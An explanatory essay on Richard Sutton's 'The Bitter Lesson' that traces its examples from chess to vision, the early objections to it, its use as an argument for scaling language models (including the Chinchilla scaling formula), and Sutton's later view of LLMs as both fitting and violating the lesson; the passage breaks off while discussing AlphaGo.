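# The Bitter Lesson and large language models: how the essay was used and how Richard Sutton reads it

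## What the 2019 essay argues, from chess to computer vision

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Richard Sutton posted on a personal website on March 13, 2019. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trying actions and favouring those that bring more reward. According to a NeurIPS conference biography, Sutton and Andrew Barto received the 2024 Turing Award for foundational work in RL. People in AI now use the essay's title to refer to its central claim: general methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

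Much of the current debate over this claim is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, that text is mostly human writing. Sutton did not discuss LLMs in the 2019 essay, so people who cite it for or against them are extending an argument about older systems.

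### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The best-known form of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers nonetheless tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed. That is a fair approximation over a single project. At Moore's law's rate, computing power grows a little under threefold during a three-year project, but about a thousandfold over twenty years.

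If computation were fixed, using knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a program, so researchers build in what they know. Sutton grants that this always helps in the short term and that researchers find it satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge obstructs further progress. This is partly because building in knowledge takes time away from the opposing approach, which is based on search and learning, and because people become committed to the approach they have invested in. Knowledge-heavy methods also tend to become complicated, which makes them harder to run at a much larger scale. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, and it is bitter because it defeats the approach that people preferred.

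Search here means using computation to try many moves or solutions and pick among them. Sutton singles out search and learning because both seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Notes on his October 2016 talk in Toronto, published in Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017), give a stricter definition: a method is scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the computation it gets. For language models, researchers now describe this relationship with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used.

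The Toronto talk already covered chess, Go, language and vision. In its abstract, the Fields Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, Sutton described the successes of the time as part of "the longest trend in AI", towards cheaper computation. So the essay stated a view he had already held for some time. Sutton confirmed this in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, saying that the essay came from long experience and was not a response to the moment. That experience included the years of symbolic AI, when researchers wrote knowledge into programs as explicit rules.

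### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game's special structure. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's win to massive, deep search. The machine examined possible moves and the sequences of replies that could follow, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best result against strong play. Researchers who had favored methods based on human knowledge complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy and that people do not play chess that way.

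Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and chess knowledge, based on the Deep Blue team's own description of the machine. At its peak, it evaluated about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chips. But it scored those positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess, including analysis of games its predecessors had lost. For example, when a rook stood behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn, one rule gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an unblocked file. That rule was critical in the second game of the match. Some two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone, which makes it a clearer example of the essay's argument. Nielsen guesses, however, that the same method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. The chess case is good evidence for the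 value of search but weaker evidence that chess knowledge was a poor investment at the time.

The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Programmers made enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, but Sutton judges that these efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. This search differed from Deep Blue's. Synced's notes call it sample-based, meaning that the program explores a sample of the possible continuations.

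Learning was also far more important in Go. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is for the player. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way without any human games. Self-play turns computation into training data, because more computing time produces more games and the rules determine the winner without a human judge. In this respect, a win at Go is like what language model researchers call a verifiable reward, a training signal from an automatic check, such as a passed software test or an accepted proof.

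### Speech recognition and vision

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. A program can estimate those probabilities from recordings without any knowledge of the vocal tract. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won, and that statistics came to dominate all of natural language processing over the following decades. Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that the recogniser improved "every time I fire a linguist".

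Deep learning then pushed speech recognition further in the same direction. Sutton credits its success to less human knowledge and more computation, "together with learning on huge training sets". Speech recognisers relied heavily on supervised learning, which uses examples that show the desired output. Here, the examples were recordings paired with transcripts that people had supplied. Sutton counts the resulting systems as a success for general methods, so he does not treat all human-produced data as built-in knowledge. He criticises researchers who design a method around "their human knowledge of the domain". *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, criticises this wording as a "giant loophole" for handcrafted training material.

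Sutton was aware of the human labour in such datasets well before 2019. In the Toronto talk, by Synced's account, he rated supervised learning as not very scalable because people must provide the training data. In the slides for another talk, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he distinguishes reinforcement learning, which involves experience (the stream of an agent's own actions, observations and rewards), from supervised learning, which "learns from special training data". He does not raise this reservation about speech recognition in the 2019 essay.

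The essay gives computer vision only a few lines. Early researchers treated vision as a search for edges or for generalized cylinders, tube-like solids that a program could combine into a model of an object. SIFT features came later. These were hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches of an image, which let a program match the patches at different sizes and angles. Deep networks learn their own features from the images. Sutton acknowledges that these networks keep some built-in structure, but "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

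The essay's first critics focused on its example of convolution. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. In a convolution, it slides one small grid of weights across the whole image, so a pattern it has learned to detect in one corner can be detected anywhere. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an output of the same size takes 100 million weights, while a single 3-by-3 convolution takes nine.

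### From history to advice

Up to this point, Sutton describes how researchers in four fields built in knowledge, gained from it for a while, and then lost to methods that used more computation. He ends the essay with broader advice. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity.

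Four cases are not enough to support all of that. In them, particular pieces of knowledge lost their value over decades as computation became exponentially cheaper, but it doesn't follow that every piece will, or when. Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately" on these grounds, since it gives no guidance to someone choosing a method for the next five or ten years. He also questions the selection of cases, because nobody builds an operating system by deep learning, and human mathematical insight has done far more than faster hardware for factoring large integers. The DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson holds mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. His example of the opposite situation is protein folding, where rapid progress came from combining machine learning with known structure such as symmetries. Dynamically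 Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning*, a newsletter from the weeks after the essay appeared, raises the related doubt that "solving intelligence" lacks a metric that matches the goal, unlike speech recognition and vision.

One of the two passages in the essay that have come to matter most is near the start, where Sutton writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. He returned to the point in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and that there is nothing wrong with putting some knowledge in and then starting to learn.

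In the other passage, at the very end of the essay, Sutton says he wants AI agents "that can discover like we can", not agents that contain "what we have discovered". He adds that building in our discoveries only makes it harder to see how discovery works. A reader who starts from this passage will be suspicious of any system filled with human findings, however well it performs. Sutton himself goes further and wants continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use by changing its network's weights.

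### The first objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that Sutton's account obscures the human contribution. People designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a frame, and a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Training data also depends on human work. One network for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph sign, which Brooks attributes to its lack of colour constancy, the human ability to see a red sign as red in varying light. Engineers might fix this with a massive new set of labelled images, but Brooks argues that deciding what the labels should teach is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a colour-processing stage directly. People also choose the network's architecture and training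 method.

Sutton's allowance for convolution partly answers this criticism. In his comparison, a convolutional network contains some human knowledge of vision, but much less than a system of edges and cylinders, and it works much better. But this reply is hard to reconcile with the essay's closing advice, because convolution builds in a symmetry of space, and Sutton lists both space and symmetries among the things to leave out. Brooks seems right that the advice, read literally, would forbid convolutional networks, one of the essay's own examples of success.

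Sutton himself offers a more workable reading. Some readers had reduced the essay to the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", which *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, sets out to refute. But Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers in 2026 that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. Similarly, *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), a blog post, credits most advances in AI to new structures that can use more computing power. No amount of computation available in 2020 would have let the plain networks of the 1990s classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But if human design is welcome whenever it scales, researchers need to know in advance which designs will scale, and the essay offers little help with that. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), a survey that sets Sutton and Brooks side by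 side, remarks dryly that the actual bitter lesson is that "we can't predict what works".

Recent experiments partly support both Brooks and Sutton. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven datasets of prose, code and mathematics. They replaced the activation function, the fixed curve a network applies to its intermediate values, with a curve fitted to one dataset during a warm-up phase. They then froze the curve and trained new models with it, carrying over only 128 numbers from the warm-up. The tuned designs improved results on all seven datasets, though curves fitted to mathematics did poorly on prose. Architecture still matters, as Brooks would expect, but the useful structure was found by optimisation rather than written by hand, which is closer to Sutton's advice.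 The models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, and it is unknown whether much larger ones would also benefit.

Brooks also argued that all the resources a system needs should be counted. He noted that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that Moore's law was slowing. Nielsen accepted the slowdown but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

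Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued in a reply quoted by Clark (2019) in *Import AI 143* that the difficulty lies in data. He based his argument on the trade-off between bias and variance. A learner with strong assumptions goes wrong when those assumptions are false (bias). A learner with weak assumptions depends heavily on the particular examples it sees (variance), and only more examples will reduce that dependence. Welling concludes that researchers need to impose little of their own knowledge when they have sufficient data, but must otherwise use that knowledge "to fill the gaps". He gives self-driving as an example of a problem that computation alone will not solve.

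This is perhaps the most useful of the early replies, because it identifies a condition that the essay leaves unstated. Cheaper computation helps a learner only if there is something to learn from. Self-play met this condition in Go, since a computer can generate as many games as it has time to play. A car cannot generate real roads, so engineers can turn to synthetic data, which programs or models generate in place of data collected from people or the world, but someone then has to make the simulation resemble real streets. Language had an advantage because people had already written an enormous amount of text and put it online.

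## How the essay became an argument for scaling language models

With so much text available, researchers could measure how a language model improves as it gets more computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell along a smooth power law as model size, training data or computation grew, as long as neither of the other two limited it. Given enough text, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% in small and large models alike.

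The details of the network's design mattered much less. Most of the models were transformers, the architecture behind nearly all LLMs. With the same number of parameters, a wide transformer with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Years of work on a network's shape could apparently improve a model less than a larger computing budget could.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. Earlier language systems usually needed extra training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 got only an instruction and, in most tests, 10 to 100 examples in its input, and its weights did not change. It answered 64% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, from an instruction alone, and 71% with examples. The higher score matched or beat those of models that were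 trained specifically for the test and also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference. Across the eight model sizes tested, performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size.

Neither paper cites Sutton's essay. The OpenAI researchers argued from their own measurements, and other people linked their work to the essay. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, did know of the essay, since his newsletter had quoted Welling's reply to it in 2019. But that is not evidence that the essay led OpenAI to scale up.

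### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern Branwen explicitly connected Sutton's essay to scaling language models within months of GPT-3's release. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) links to the essay and restates its lesson as "the harder and bigger, the better". Branwen was impressed by GPT-3's plain design, which had one objective (predicting the next token), one uniform architecture and no built-in mechanism for learning new tasks from examples. Its loss was also about what researchers would have predicted by extending earlier curves, so a company could estimate in advance how much a larger model would improve. Language models seemed to be the clearest case yet of a general method beating specialised ones.

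But Branwen's claim is stronger than Sutton's. Under the "strong scaling hypothesis", once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Sutton doesn't claim in his essay that any existing method is enough. Branwen thought OpenAI was betting on the strong version, while DeepMind still expected to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one and scale each.

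Branwen's argument that better text prediction should produce something like reasoning starts from prediction error, measured in bits per character. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7, and the remaining gap consists of rare, difficult cases, such as keeping track of who has died in a story. A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random for someone named Janelle adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its error. Small improvements late in training could therefore reflect large improvements in understanding. Branwen had once found this argument unconvincing, because the approach might have required more text than exists or far larger models than anyone could build. GPT-3 made those worries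 less pressing.

In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen concluded that automated architecture search had wasted computation compared with simply enlarging a standard model. Architecture search uses computation to find better network designs without human experts, which sounds like what Sutton recommends. Enlarging a model also replaces human insight with computation, so a researcher could not have used the lesson to choose between the two approaches.

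### A term of praise

"Pilled" is internet slang for converted to a belief, and by 2025 people were calling AI systems and attitudes "bitter lesson-pilled". Raykar (2025), in a guide to building AI products, uses the phrase to rank architectures by how little they depend on human knowledge. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in 2026 used it as a criticism, saying that being obsessed with what human intelligence can teach AI is the "least bitter lesson pilled thing". The essay had also reached readers outside the field, including an economist preparing to teach, who calls it "a famous article" in Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026*.

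The clearest example from a leading laboratory comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Boris Cherny, whom Lichtenberg (2026) identifies as the head of its coding agent, Claude Code, discussed the essay on a Y Combinator podcast. The newsletter writer Alastair dates the episode to February 17, 2026, and reports that Anthropic keeps a framed copy of the essay on the wall. Cherny calls all the code around a model "scaffolding". According to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on the episode, he says engineers constantly choose between adding scaffolding, which might improve results in some area by perhaps 10 to 20%, and waiting for the next model.

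In practice, this means writing fewer rules and expecting to delete them. According to Transcripts Wiki's *bitter lesson*, one of Cherny's rules is to avoid fine-tuning (further training on specialised examples) whenever the best general model will do. Cherny also designs for the model expected in six months. Transcripts Wiki's *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* reports that Claude Code suited its users poorly in its first months, but that the approach worked once Claude Opus 4 arrived. Later in 2026, The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reported that the team had removed most of the agent's standing instructions as the models improved. Raykar gives similar advice but leaves more room for craft, saying that developers should let a model act and learn from feedback where they can, be ready to discard special-purpose parts, and save their ingenuity for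 problems that more computation will not solve.

This is sensible advice for a product team whose supplier keeps releasing better models. But Cherny is planning for the next few months, while Sutton's claim is about decades of research. The advice also works only if somebody else improves the model. The researchers building the next model cannot wait for it and need to know what to scale.

### Text as the second ingredient

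Kaplan and colleagues had already found that returns diminish if the model grows while its training text stays the same. But they thought the text could grow more slowly than the model, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". For ten times more computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that recommendation. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

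L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to the limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and the two exponents determine how quickly each extra loss shrinks as N or D grows. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

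If D stays at 300 billion tokens, a typical amount for large models at the time, the data term B/D^β is about 0.25. As N grows, A/N^α approaches zero, but the loss stays above E + B/D^β, or about 1.94. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and trained on that much text, has a predicted loss of 1.99, so even an infinitely large model would improve on it by only 0.05. Ten times as much text would divide the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, and lower the minimum loss to 1.82.

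Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The constants themselves are now of historical interest. At the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their own estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, ten times more text shrinks the data term about 2.3 times. The predicted losses under both sets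 of constants are:

| Model and training text | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Infinitely large model, 3 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 1.87 |

Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla does about as well as an infinitely large model trained on as much text as Gopher. Under the 2024 constants, the infinite model does slightly better, but its loss still has a floor that only more text can lower.

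The formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between model size and text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a given budget a larger model means less text. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power β/(α + β). Since α and β are nearly equal, this power is close to one half, and model size and text should both grow roughly with the square root of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the best ratio of text to parameters therefore stays nearly constant. For Chinchilla it was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it will be cheaper to run.

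These figures depend on the kind of text and the training method. On another collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) sets the two exponents equal and estimates them at 0.353. For diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla rule. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula fits the original data well but becomes less accurate for larger training runs the further their computation exceeds that of the runs used to fit it. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law.

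The need for more text matters most for Sutton's argument. Under the square-root rule, the thousandfold growth in computation that Moore's law would bring over twenty years requires about thirty times more text, which cheaper chips do not provide. People had even helped to select the text for the early scaling experiments. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only links with a score of at least three from other users' votes, as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting or useful.

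### Whose knowledge counts

In an ICLR Blogposts article on the "human knowledge loophole", Anna Rogers separates two readings of the essay. On the "soft" reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading. If scale means only computation and model size, the scaling formula contradicts the hard reading, because the text sets a floor on the loss.

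Rogers mainly asks whether LLMs support even the soft reading, and the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. An LLM contains little of that, but a lot of knowledge from the people who wrote its training text. Rogers argues that scaling has made the field more dependent on human knowledge while giving researchers less control over it. Sutton has since raised a similar doubt about LLMs.

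In Rogers's view, the essay's opening examples of chess and Go misled its readers. A game program can generate its own data, choose which positions to learn from, and rely on every result. Text comes from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers does not think synthetic text removes the problem, because the model that generates it learned from text that people wrote. In slides for the ICLR Blogposts article, she says that synthetic examples can teach a format, such as how to write a summary, but cannot supply the facts. This is convincing for facts about the world, but less so for mathematics or programming, where an automatic check can confirm an answer that no person wrote.

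Some uses of human data resemble the methods that Sutton criticised. Rogers gives the example of developers who choose training text by testing which selections raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers sees them as collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern, whereas early AI researchers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes a similar comparison by Beren Millidge. Laboratories spend billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and example answers for specific skills. Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", when programmers wrote experts' rules into code.

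But learning from human text is different from coding rules by hand. A language model can pick up patterns that nobody has stated explicitly, which a programmer couldn't write down as rules. Deep Blue's rule about rooks would have stayed the same on a faster machine, whereas the formula predicts that a larger language model will get more out of the same text. GPT-3 could do some word unscrambling and three-digit addition without being given rules for either. This is why Raykar sees the lesson as a spectrum, on which LLMs rely less on human knowledge than other general-purpose AI architectures do. The distinction is weakest for the expert-written answers that Millidge describes, because somebody decides in advance which skill the model should have.

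In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask defends the use of human text by arguing that a system would need an enormous amount of computation to rediscover everything that evolution and human culture have already found. That is a good reason to start with human text today, but it doesn't settle what will work best in the long run, because Sutton always accepted that human knowledge helps at first.

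Rogers argues that models will need new writing from people because language and the world keep changing, and that people have little reason to provide it if they get nothing in return. She therefore wants training methods that can trace what a model has learned back to the people who contributed it, so that they can receive credit and have an incentive to write more.

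## Sutton's verdict: language models as both an example and a violation

In April 2025, Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argued against relying on human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, RL programs mastered games and other closed problems with exact rewards. In the era of human data, LLMs became far more general by learning from text, but they lacked the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, which AlphaZero had shown by finding new strategies in chess and Go. Silver and Sutton expect a coming era of experience to combine that ability with the generality of LLMs.

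Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they point out that existing human data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, and they think developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model. They also argue that if an expert scores an answer before anyone has tried it out, the model can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They would rather reward a model for what happens after its answer is used, such as a student's exam results. They imagine a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such explanations by testing ideas against the world, which a model that only imitates people cannot do.

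Sutton discussed how LLMs relate to the 2019 essay in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. People often sum up his position as "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled", but in *Richard Sutton* (2025) both that phrase and the headline that Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end are Patel's words. When Patel put the description to him, Sutton said it was "an interesting question" whether LLMs fit the lesson. He said they use enormous computation, at least until they reach the limits of the internet, but they also take in a lot of human knowledge, and adding more of it makes them better, which "feels good". He expected systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. If that happens, LLMs will be another instance of the mistake he described in 2019.

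In May 2026 Sutton posted a 26-word version of the lesson on X. In the Sequoia Capital interview that August, he recalled it as advice to researchers not to let human knowledge distract them and to focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. When Alfred Lin, one of the hosts, suggested that this meant "rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed the phrase to "rather than scaling with human input". The correction matters for LLMs because Sutton objects to needing people to supply the data, not to needing a lot of it. An agent that learns from experience also needs a great deal of data.

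Lin then asked whether LLMs were consistent with the essay, and Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example. He said they became much more capable by taking in the internet and using enormous computation, as the lesson would predict. But the internet is finite and far smaller than the world, so reliance on human knowledge may eventually hold them back, a point he hedged with "it seems like it could be." He also called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he estimated to be 20 or 25 percent of intelligence.

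Since GPT-3, Sutton's claim that language models are an example of the bitter lesson has needed little defence. His claim that they also violate it is a forecast that depends on human text running short, language model developers finding no good substitute, and someone else moving beyond human knowledge before they do.

### The supply of text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by humans was about 300 trillion tokens, and plausibly between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters.

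Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", and they had a point, at least about OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist later released the pretraining losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and they had barely changed for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes how little difference there was between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

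*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. An improvement of that size would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

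So the slowdown of 2023 to 2025 was not a sign that pretraining had reached its limit, and it may have had little to do with text. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. That seems at least as plausible as a sudden change in the supply of data. The loss figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't show how much text each model was trained on, how much of it people wrote, or how often passages were repeated.

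The measurement also has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. A model could also get better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving equally on other text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of model capability show no matching break in their trends. Still, loss has also kept falling for Anthropic's models, according to a curve published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer.

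Developers can also get more out of the text that people have already written. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Jerry Han took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. The newer collections came from broader scrapes of the web and better filtering. They made training 12 times more compute-efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These runs used about 30,000 times less computation than GPT-3, so the proportions may differ for large models. If they hold, developers can improve models more with a finite internet than a count of its tokens suggests. But most of the gain came from making better use of human writing, so the models still have the dependence on it that Sutton and Rogers both describe.

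Pretraining loss also leaves out the RL that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to RL. OpenAI was improving its models mainly by the kind of learning that Silver and Sutton recommend, while its pretraining stayed about the same. This is better evidence for their view of where progress would come from than for their view that human data was nearly exhausted. The supply of human data is finite and must run out eventually if models keep growing, but by late 2026 this limit had not stopped pretraining from improving.

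### Synthetic data and the big world

The limited amount of data on the internet would matter less if computers could generate more. Sonya Huang, the other Sequoia host, asked whether generating synthetic data is a general method that uses computation. Sutton said no and called it "a big mistake".

His reason is what he and his colleagues in Alberta call the big world hypothesis: the world is far more complex than any agent in it. It contains many other agents, and an agent could hardly hold a complete model of another as complex as itself. So every agent has to rely on very rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A simulator that generates data has the same problem, because it describes a small world and will get things wrong. Sutton's examples are the wear in a robot's motors and what Huang was thinking at that moment.

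Khurram Javed, another former student, wrote the paper on the hypothesis and joined Sutton for the interview. Javed argued that a person has to decide which synthetic data is good. Huang suggested that developers could use the loss curve instead, by training on two datasets and seeing which works better. Javed then asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. To make a drone fly by echolocation, as a bat does, a company would first have to hire experts who already knew what the training data should contain, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

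Huang's best counterexample was self-driving. She understood that many of the newer companies train their cars mainly in simulation, then adjust them to real roads, and that this works very well. Javed didn't dispute the results, but asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. They would have trained a car, found that the simulation differed too much from the road, fixed the simulation and tried again. The engineers are then learning from the real world for the car, and Javed would rather the car did this itself. He doesn't object to simulators that an agent learns from its own experience, because the agent can correct them when they are wrong. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is driving.

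This is a good argument that synthetic data is limited by human work, but it doesn't show that using synthetic data is a mistake. A simulator that takes a large team several attempts can still be worth building, especially when a learner would otherwise make its early errors on a public road. Human work may also become less of a limit. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to new training methods, possibly as soon as 2027. If models can design and test training data themselves, the answer to Javed's question about the vacation is less obvious.

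The argument is weakest where people can write down the rules exactly, as Sutton accepts for games and mathematics. A Go program can compute what each move does to the board, and the proof-checking language Lean determines what each step does to a proof. Silver and Sutton's written objection is therefore narrower than the podcast remark. They say that any static procedure for generating data will soon fall behind a model that keeps improving, and that the data must improve with the model. Self-play meets that condition because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

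### AlphaGo and the lock-in argument

Patel asked Sutton why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that in every case of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and then used scalable methods, and that this never has to be bad. In practice, though, he said "it has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and those with truly scalable methods overtake them. He said he was speculating about the psychology behind this.

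AlphaGo is a good test because it started with human knowledge. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from some 160,000 online games. The program then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, was given only the rules and began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

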